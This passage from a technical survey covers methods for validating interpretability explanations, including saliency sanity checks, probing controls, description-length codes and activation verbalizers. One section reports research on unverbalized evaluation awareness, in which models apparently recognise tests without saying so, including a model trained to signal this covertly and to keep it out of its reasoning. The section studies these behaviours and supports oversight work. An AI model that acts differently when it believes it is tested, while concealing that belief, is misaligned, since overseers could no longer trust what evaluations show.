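An experimenter can also keep the explainer unchanged, destroy what the object has learned, and check whether the explanation stays the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a classifier that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different explanation.

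Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new classifier until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

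Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They had looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture, but an edge detector draws similar outlines without access to the classifier.

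Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image. After randomisation, their maps had the wrong pattern of positive and negative values, but the bird in the test photograph was still visible. A verbalizer that mostly repeats its input could mislead readers in the same way, because its text would fit the passage however the target had processed it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that noise passes the weight test too easily. A method does well on the test if its maps change when the weights are randomised. The change is usually measured with a similarity score that depends on how the maps from before and after randomisation vary together. The paper proved that the expected score is lowest when the two maps are unrelated, unless they tend to vary in opposite directions. A method that draws random dots each time therefore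 does very well on the test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient maps to pass.

Randomisation also leaves part of the classifier intact. If only the upper layers are randomised, the lower ones still respond to hats and faces and ignore plain grass. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 image classes still correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

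In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient on this test. The researchers conclude that randomisation can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, also treats randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

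Written explanations have the same problem with noise. NLAs sample their text at random, so two explanations of the same activation will differ. An experimenter therefore has to check that explanations of different objects differ more than repeated explanations of one object. Fully random networks raise another problem. If a verbalizer has only been given activations from trained models, its text might change completely just because the input is unfamiliar, which would not show that it had described the original activations correctly.

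### Counting false positives across objects

Swapping in other trained models avoids that difficulty. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used 20 fine-tuned copies of each of four open models. Each copy had its own secret word to hint at, like the earlier moon, ship and snow models. The researchers gave the original model and the copy the same neutral prompt, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the difference to a verbalizer trained on the original model.

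The explanations named the secret word for most of the copies, most often at tokens before the user's prompt. The text up to those tokens is the same formatting and system prompt for every copy of a given model, so it cannot explain why the explanations name "moon" for one copy and "ship" for another. This rules out the kind of textual hints that complicated the earlier results from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*.

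But the verbalizer might just like certain words. To check, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the explanations of each copy named every copy's secret word:

C(i, j) = share of explanations of object i that name the property of object j

The results form a table in which the diagonal cells, where i = j, contain correct answers and all other cells contain false positives. These invented figures show how to read one:

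| Secret word of the copy | Names "book" | Names "moon" | Names "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | **45%** | 1% | 1% |
| moon | 40% | **20%** | 1% |
| ship | 40% | 1% | **15%** |

"Book" has the highest hit rate, but the explanations name it almost as often when it is wrong, so a reader who sees the word learns very little about which copy produced the activation. "Moon" is 20 times as common in the correct row as in the others. With the other rows as the null condition, the likelihood gap is 4.3 bits for "moon" and 0.2 bits for "book".

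The real tables had a similar problem. Most false positives were rare, but "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations of Qwen2.5-7B copies trained on other words. "Song" was also common across copies. The rate is high partly because the researchers generated four versions of each explanation and counted a mention if any version contained the word. If the four were independent, a 12% chance of "book" in each would produce the 40% rate. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing explanations across several fine-tuned models before interpreting any of them.

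They used the same table to check whether further training, which rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secret word, had improved it or just taught it to mention more nouns. On seven Qwen copies not used in its training, the average rate of correct mentions rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while most false-positive rates stayed below 2%. This is good evidence that the verbalizer had learned to use the activations. However, it also began to name "snow" for several other copies, in up to 12.6% of explanations.

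A cross-object table can also reveal errors that a likelihood gap misses. If a verbalizer swapped its answers, as with the misplaced descriptions of the 32 units, the high numbers would be in the wrong cells. But the experimenter has to know the right answer for each object.

The objects being compared must also differ in the property that the explanations describe. In one training run with a smaller reward for the secret word, nearly every explanation came to mention hints, secrets or guessing games, whatever the input. These statements were true because all 20 copies of the model hide a word. Comparing the copies with one another therefore could not show that the statements were ungrounded. Showing that would require comparing the copies with a model that hides no word.

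Changing the prompt instead of the model gives a less certain baseline. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives models with a hidden concept tasks such as multiplying 15 by 27, and treats any mention of the concept by the oracle as a sign of bias or fabrication. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered secret words from neutral prompts, so some of those mentions could be genuine readings of the model. Running the same multiplication through a model with a different secret would help distinguish genuine readings from bias or fabrication.

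### Altering the object in a known direction

Researchers often want to know about a model's state when they have no correct answer to check against. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which models don't always mention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. However, Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

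Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this awareness with an NLA on Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A grader model flagged explanations that referred to a test, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if it had at least one flag. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they varied conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measurement changed as expected.

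Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The NLA also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), which they treat as an approximate noise floor.

With only 50 transcripts, the true floor could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% means little. The floor also depends on the rule that one flagged explanation is enough to flag a transcript. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.08% per explanation would produce a 4% floor, and a rate of 1% would produce a 39% floor. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have correctly described the topic, which the grader then counted as a belief about being tested.

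Next, they changed the activations directly. They computed a vector by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. Adding this vector steers the model towards evaluation awareness, and subtracting it steers the model away. On all six evaluations where they tried both, the NLA's measurement rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. This happened even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions on which the model did not mention being tested.

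Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measurement fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Steering provides the best evidence of grounding here, because the prompt stays the same. If the NLA had only been describing the prompt, subtracting a vector from the activations would not have reduced its references to testing. The evidence would have been stronger if the responses had also stayed the same, because steering can change what the model writes, and the NLA read activations from those responses.

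Steering does not show that the NLA detects a belief. The vector came from a prompt about testing, so adding it may simply insert the idea of a test, which then appears in the explanation. The realistic prompts do not show it either, because they change the text, and an NLA that only recognised exam questions would produce the same result. Some of the flagged explanations seem to be about format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a coding benchmark. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise famous benchmarks by itself.

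Šekrst and Geld make the general objection that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would move in the same direction under all three manipulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measurement and the belief move together, not that a 20% rate means a 20% belief. But even this claim assumes the state behind the measurement is the belief. A better test would separate the belief from the features that usually accompany it, for example by putting benchmark formatting into ordinary conversations and disguising real evaluations as casual requests.

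Another option is to train a model to reveal the correct answer. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response when it recognises an evaluation, and not to discuss the evaluation in its reasoning. When they gave it no information about the setting, it used the symbol on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. When they told it in the system prompt that it was in an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%.

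They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with linear probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words, but none of these methods could do so reliably. They did not test NLAs. The symbol is an imperfect label for awareness in general, because it mostly follows exam-like questions when the prompt contains no statement. However, it provides an answer for each individual prompt, which the three manipulations could not.

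### Choosing a control

Each control rules out some sources of an explanation's content and leaves others.

| Control | Source of content that it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | Memorised answers | Input information that one object makes easier to read than another |
| Prediction from the text alone | Side information | Anything that a better reader could have inferred from the text |
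| Random weights | Content that does not need a trained model | Noise |
| Same text, different fine-tuned model | Side information | A habit of naming a word that happens to be correct |
| Table of mentions across objects | The explainer's prior | Claims that are true of every object in the table |
| Alteration in a known direction | Content unrelated to the altered state | Other features that change along with that state |

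*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows why one control is rarely enough. Probes on all five models tested easily beat a control with shuffled labels, but probes on only three models beat, across most layers, a classifier given only the words of the scenario. Shuffled labels alone would not have revealed that the text might have been enough in the other two.

Shuffling labels separately for each example is an especially weak control, because even the most powerful probe can only guess the labels of new examples. Hewitt and Liang instead give every occurrence of a word the same random tag, so a powerful probe can learn the tags and do well on new sentences. A score near chance on shuffled labels shows that the test has no obvious fault, but does not measure how much the probe could have memorised. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports that pairing written rationales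 with random claims reduced accuracy to about 12.5%, which is chance level and the best that a reader seeing only the rationales could have done.

It helps to list the rival explanations and find a control for each. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) does this for an experiment that inserts one model's activations into another. Inserting the receiving model's own activations left its accuracy at 8.84%, so the insertion procedure did not reduce accuracy. Inserting random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero, so not just any vector of that length would work.

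Failures need controls too, because an explainer may miss something that is plainly there. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested whether an activation oracle could tell which answer a model had chosen before it began to reason. As a positive control, the experimenters gave the oracle activations from after the model had written its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. A failure with the first wording would therefore not have been evidence that the model had not yet chosen.

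## Description length and usable information

A probe can be almost as accurate on a memorised task as on a real one. Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their large probe to show the difference between real and random part-of-speech tags. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov keep the large probe and change the measure. They count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. A rule that holds throughout the data takes far fewer bits to convey than thousands of memorised tags.

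Suppose a sender has activations x and labels y, and a receiver has only the activations. If both have a probe p that predicts labels from activations, sending the labels takes

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. A label that the probe gives probability 0.95 takes 0.07 bits. Without a probe, each of K equally likely labels takes log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits for the 45 tags. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe. If the sender could supply it for free, a probe that had memorised every label would make the message look free as well.

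### Two ways to convey the probe

The *online code* never sends the probe. Sender and receiver agree in advance on its design, its random seed and its training procedure, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits a small first block at log₂ K bits a label.
2. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far, which gives them identical probes.
3. The sender encodes the next block with that probe, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the labels run out.

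If tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, θᵢ is the probe trained on those labels and S is the number of blocks, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

For example, take 100 binary labels in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probes for the remaining three blocks give each correct label a probability of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 respectively, the whole message takes 28.2 bits. For a property that is harder to learn, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, and the message would take 39.2 bits. Final accuracy would be the same for both properties because the last probe is equally good in both cases.

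The *variational code* does send the probe. Sending every weight at full precision would be wasteful, so the sender conveys a probability distribution β over the weights, starting from a prior distribution α that both sides already have:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − average over θ from β of Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can stay close to the prior and adds almost no bits. Training a probe to minimise the total therefore removes units that save fewer bits than they add.

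### What the codes found in ELMo

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's tasks and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell lists the result for real tags, then for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
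| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. That is enough to predict the random tags, which depend only on the word, but not the real tags of words like "run", which vary. Accuracy is therefore higher on the random task. Both codes still need far more bits for the random tags, because the probe has to learn them word by word. On layer 1, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but kept 272 and 260 for the random ones.

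The comparison gave similar results across ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten designs, while accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight. The ranking by code length is more reliable than the ratio, which varied more with the probe design. On layer 1, the online code stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits for real tags but ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits for random tags.

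Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word embeddings had random weights. On a larger set of part-of-speech tags, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the online code was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one. The online and variational codes usually agreed on which network had the shorter code. An exception was layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 kilobits), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

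### Why the activation adds no Shannon information

Both codes are shorter when a probe can learn the property from the activations with little effort. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues question why effort should count. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between an activation and a tag. Any probe's loss is at least as large as the true uncertainty about the tag given the activation, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that finds structure in the activations is no different from one that learns the task.

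They then show that anyone who accepts this view knows the answer before running the experiment. If T is the tag, S is the sentence and BERT is the language model under study,

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

Both inequalities hold because processing cannot add information. BERT⁻¹ exists if no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption. Since the two ends of the chain are equal, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

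For grounding, Denamganaï's point that the weights and the text determine the activation is enough, and it doesn't require an inverse. If A is the activation and the model is fixed, then for any fact Y,

H(Y | S, A) = H(Y | S), and therefore I(Y;A|S) = 0

This result holds for Alice's country, a suspicion of being tested, and the model's next word. It also holds for a verbalizer's text, if the verbalizer receives no other information about Y. The result changes only if the model can vary. For example, if 20 fine-tuned copies of a model receive the same prompt, an activation can convey up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits about which copy produced it.

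Mutual information cannot distinguish a good verbalizer from a bad one because it assumes a reader with unlimited computation, which makes it zero for every verbalizer. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a table that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary number. The number has the same mutual information with the sentence's grammar as BERT's activations do, though nobody could parse the sentence from it.

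### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a fixed class of readers, V. This could be all linear probes, or all the classifiers that one can get by fine-tuning a certain language model. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any reader in the class achieves:

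H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

*Usable information* is the lowest loss without the source minus the lowest loss with it:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If the best linear probe leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty about a label that started with 1 bit, the activation contains 0.6 bits of information about the label that linear probes can use. When the probe can be any function, this measure becomes ordinary mutual information.

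Computation can create usable information when the class of predictors is limited. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message whose key can be worked out in principle. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted one. A language model similarly turns a sentence into activations from which a linear probe can recover its grammar.

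This definition largely resolves the dispute with Pimentel and colleagues, whose results show why it was needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they cannot contain less information than fastText's vectors. Yet in six of 11 languages, BERT's estimated gain over fastText in information about part of speech was zero or negative. In Turkish, the best probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", naming the proposal by Xu and colleagues as a possible one. Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the same theorem that mutual information was not the right quantity to measure.

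The second view is more useful for explanations, because people read explanations to avoid recomputing what the model did. But Pimentel and colleagues were right that someone has to justify the choice of probe. Usable information makes that choice explicit but does not determine which class of probes is correct.

### Conditioning on the text

To find out what a source adds to side information B, Hewitt and colleagues define a conditional form:

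I_V(X→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

In practice, they train one probe on B together with the activation and another on B together with a vector of zeros, then subtract the losses. The result can differ from comparing a probe on the activation alone with a probe on B alone. Suppose a label consists of two independent coin tosses, and B reveals one while the activation reveals the other. Each provides 1 bit, so comparing the separate probes gives a difference of zero. But once B is known, the activation reduces the remaining uncertainty from 1 bit to none, so the conditional measure gives 1 bit.

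On ELMo, the simple comparison with word embeddings gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while the conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was therefore in information the word embedding already supplied, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity is harder to read from layer 2. In RoBERTa, a later model, part-of-speech information that the word alone doesn't supply also lasted into much deeper layers than the simple comparison suggested. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

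The same formula works for a written explanation E. It becomes I_V(E→Y|S), where S is the input text and Y is something the object does. Like the conditional likelihood gap, it can be positive even though the Shannon version is zero. REV and RORA, two measures for free-text rationales, build on this conditional form.

### Charging for the explanation

Usable information treats the explanation as free, so a reader could receive a thousand words of which only three matter. A *two-part code* adds a charge for the text:

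total bits = L(e) + L(y | e, s)

Here L(e) is the length of the encoded explanation, and L(y | e, s) is the length of the object's encoded behaviour for a reader who has the explanation and the side information. The explanation is worth sending if the sum of these lengths is less than the length of the encoded behaviour without the explanation.

Suppose a reader has to predict whether a neuron is active at each token in a series. Without an explanation, the reader can only guess, and each label takes 1 bit to send. The sender and reader have agreed on a list of 2,048 possible explanations, so identifying one takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. If the chosen explanation lets the reader put probability 0.9 on each correct label, each label takes 0.152 bits, a saving of 0.848 bits. The total saving is 10.2 bits after 12 labels and 11.02 bits after 13, so it first exceeds the 11 bits used to send the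 explanation at the thirteenth label.

That assumes the reader favors the correct label every time. If the reader gives its preferred answer probability 0.9 and is right nine times in ten, the average saving is 0.53 bits per label, and the explanation needs 21 labels to make up for its length. Counting the description's length also corrects for luck. Among 2,048 descriptions that assign labels at random, about one will match any given 11 labels perfectly. This is why *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which applies description length to short texts written by research agents, requires the list of descriptions and the decoding method to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

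Counting the explanation's bits addresses one weakness of the likelihood gap. Invented sentences can leave the gap unchanged, but in a two-part code they add bits to the explanation and save none on the behaviour. A surprising claim also has opposite effects on the two measures. Its low probability under the null condition makes −log₂ p(e|s) large, which allows a large gap. In the two-part code, the same quantity can serve as the claim's length, which has to be offset by bits saved on the behaviour.

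However, a short total does not guarantee an explanation. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a historical essay on the theory, points out that a hypothesis that just specifies the data can also reach the minimum. For a neuron, the equivalent is a text that lists its activity token by token. The useful target is an almost minimal total in which the first part, the hypothesis, is short.

The method also doesn't suit an explanation of a single decision. Revealing a yes-or-no answer saves at most about 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, and almost any sentence takes more bits than that to encode. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) avoid this by giving the explanations to both sides without counting their length and applying the online code only to the labels. They used 10,000 pairs of sentences from e-SNLI, a dataset in which people explain whether one sentence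 follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Written explanations greatly shortened the code, especially alongside the original sentences, and marking the important words shortened it even more.

People wrote those explanations to justify the correct answer. The explanations alone also shortened the code considerably. For example, the explanation "Being in a crowd means not alone" largely gives away that the sentences contradict each other. The experiment therefore measures how much the explanations help with the task, and it provides no evidence about how any model reached its answers.

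### How to price a text

The 11-bit length came from a list that somebody had to draw up. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) identifies this dependence on the choice of code as a main problem with two-part codes, because the same hypothesis can be short under one code and long under another. A four-token explanation takes 62 bits if every token in a 50,257-token vocabulary has the same code length. It then needs 74 labels to save that many bits. If a language model assigns those four tokens a joint probability of 2⁻²⁰, the explanation takes 20 bits and needs 24 labels.

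According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), the choice of code changes the best total by at most a constant, provided the codes can express any computation. But the constant can be much larger than 11 bits, so this limit doesn't help with short explanations.

An experimenter can condition a language model's code lengths on the side information. Repeating the input then adds few bits to the explanation, and it also saves few bits in describing the behaviour, because the reader already has the input. But these code lengths favour common wording, so "lagomorph" takes more bits than "rabbit" for the same content. Counting tokens, as *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) does, avoids that bias but treats a vague word the same as a precise one. It is a sensible precaution to report separately the length of the text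 and the bits it saves in describing the behaviour, so that others can apply a different measure of length.

### Description length for feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder feature has no text at first, but its dictionary has a description length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the list of active features as a message and the dictionary as the means of decoding it. If L₀ of D features are active and each value needs B bits, one activation costs at most about

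L₀ (B + log₂ D)

because the sender has to identify each active feature and give its value. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits a value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers in the original activation at the same precision would take 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one feature active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure is the product of the 7 bits and the 1,999 bits needed to identify the entry. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but 30% fewer instead of 90%, and it reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the comparison treats the alternatives as exact.

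The same trade-off appeared in a comparison of autoencoders that were trained on handwritten digits and had equal reconstruction error. Very wide dictionaries learned whole digits, much like copies of the training images, and narrow ones learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share.

Description length can also discourage needless splitting of features. Suppose features A and B each occur 10% of the time, independently. Coding them separately takes 0.938 bits on average. Replacing them with three features, "A only", "B only" and "both", reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity target favours the split, but the description grows to 0.954 bits. If A and B nearly always occur together, the split shortens the description and is worthwhile.

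Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, extended the method to features that occupy several dimensions. They add up the bits needed to specify which blocks of directions are active, the values within those blocks, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Identifying one active block out of 8,000 takes 13 bits, while identifying three separate directions out of 24,000 takes 41. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size tested. Reconstruction quality alone could not have shown whether blocks were better than single directions, because it improved whenever the researchers made the dictionary or the blocks larger.

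The totals still depend on which parts are counted. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) excludes the dictionary because it treats it as shared infrastructure. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary above takes 134 million bits, which adds 134 bits per token when spread over a million tokens but only about 0.01 over ten billion.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that researchers ultimately want short descriptions of a network's computation, and that short descriptions of its activations or weights are only proxies for this. A complete record of the computation would be faithful but too long to be useful, so *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) looks for the simplest explanation that stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. None of these description lengths tests whether a feature's name is accurate, since someone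 could label the stroke features at random without changing the total.

### Grading a text

Voita and Titov built their method to grade representations. Their labels are known properties such as parts of speech, and their probe learns any relation it can find between activations and labels. To grade an explanation, an experimenter first has to replace the correct labels with the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes. Otherwise an explanation that argues well for the right answer will score well even if the model chose the wrong one.

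The experimenter also has to decide whether the reader may learn from examples. With the 32 units whose descriptions had all moved to the wrong unit, a fixed reader who takes the descriptions literally might give the correct labels a probability of 0.1. Each label would then take 3.32 bits to encode, compared with 1 bit without the descriptions, so the false descriptions would never shorten the code. A trained reader can learn which description belongs to which unit. Specifying one of the possible rearrangements of 32 descriptions takes about 118 bits, and at 0.848 bits saved per label, the savings exceed this after 139 labels. With enough data, even an ideal code will therefore be shorter with a set of false descriptions than with none.

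Usable information is more lenient still, because it doesn't penalize the reader for having to learn the rearrangement. Xu and colleagues also require that every reader in V be able to ignore the source, so misleading text can never score below zero on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the score for an individual case can be negative. A single fixed reader who cannot ignore the text can also have a negative average score, which is an advantage when grading explanations because it shows that the plain meaning of the text is misleading.

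A score from a fixed reader depends on what that reader can compute. If a model has to answer 17 × 24, an explanation containing "408" gives usable information only to a reader who can't multiply. As readers become more capable, the usable information in a given explanation tends to shrink, and for a reader with the target's weights and unlimited computation it falls to zero. Scores from different readers are therefore not comparable. Perez and colleagues likewise compare codelengths only under the same learning procedure. To reduce the dependence on any one model, they let the sender choose the best of M models for each block and add log₂ M bits to the codelength for each choice.

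The multiplication example also reveals a problem that no choice of reader solves. The explainer may have read "408" from the target's activation, or it may have multiplied the numbers itself. Computation creates usable information whichever model does the computing, so I_V(E→Y|S) is the same in both cases. To separate them, the experimenter needs a second explanation, E₀, from the same explainer with the same text but without the object:

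added value of the object = L(Y | S, E₀) − L(Y | S, E)

If both explanations contain "408", the difference is zero, however much either one helps the reader.

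## What an explainer can say without seeing the object

The easiest way to get an explanation without the object is to give the explainer the text instead. Li and colleagues did this for two kinds of verbalizer. *Patchscopes*, which needs no training, inserts one activation from the target into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the model finish the sentence. *Latent Interpretation Tuning*, or LIT, trains a model to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every input token at one layer. In the main experiments, the target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

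### Answering from the text alone

Earlier researchers had evaluated these methods on six kinds of fact. In one task, the target reads a passage that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The other tasks ask where a dish comes from, which sport and position an athlete plays, which company makes a product, and which constellation a star belongs to. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the passage and the question, but no activation. An answer counted as correct if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

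| Method | What the model receives | Llama, average | Ministral, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | The passage | 64% | 68% |

With Llama, LIT did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and positions (66% against 59%), but worse on dishes (45% against 58%). Patchscopes did worse on average, even though the researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer, which gave 32 answers for Llama, and counted a question as correct if any answer was right. The method is also unstable. Its Llama average rose from 38% to 49% when the researchers reran it with the inputs processed in sequence instead of on separate GPUs.

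LIT may have used information from the target even though it tied with the text-only model. The fact that Japan uses the yen is stored in both LIT and the target, so the answer is the same whichever of them supplied it. The baseline shows that the tasks cannot tell us which one did, just as noise images showed that ARO-Flickr could not test whether a model had used the picture.

### Rebuilding the text from the activation

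LIT never saw the passage, so a defender of verbalizers could argue that matching a model that did see it is an achievement. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations contain enough of the passage to answer the questions. They trained an *inverter*, a model that reconstructs text from its activations, on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. They then gave its reconstructions to a model without access to the activations and asked it the same questions.

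Reconstructions from every token's activations were almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. An ordinary Llama model answering from these reconstructions averaged 64%, the same as LIT. With only one activation, the best inverter scored 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers from these garbled texts still averaged 31%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes with 32 attempts and about 10% for Patchscopes with one attempt at the same layer.

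This shows that LIT could have answered by rebuilding the passage internally, though not that it did. A correct answer on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the target's own knowledge.

### Giving the target different knowledge

An experimenter could separate the two models' knowledge by using a different model as the verbalizer. Li and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's activations, but LIT then scored at most 20% on any task, so it extracted almost no information from them. The researchers changed the target model's knowledge instead.

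They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. For each person, they had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews, and they fine-tuned the target on these texts. The target then read only "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the verbalizer had to supply the attributes. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

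- In the original, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same people have one another's attributes. Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are made up. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

This is the strongest of the three tests because the possible sources of an answer lead to different answers. The target receives identical words in the original and shuffled versions, so a verbalizer that recovers the text and infers the answer from the name will output "Pakistan" both times. Only information from the target can change the answer to "France". On the currency questions, the text, the verbalizer's prior and the target's knowledge all led to the same answer.

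Li and colleagues compare the shuffling to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where high accuracy is evidence of memorisation. Here, high accuracy would be evidence that the verbalizer had read the target, because only the target has learned the shuffled facts.

These are the results for Llama on the country question:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 17% | 72% |
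| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A text-only baseline can be too easy to beat if the baseline model is bad at the answer format. LIT would have looked good on the original version alone, where it got twice as many countries right as the text-only model. But LIT had learned to answer briefly, while the text-only model was often too wordy to answer within 20 tokens.

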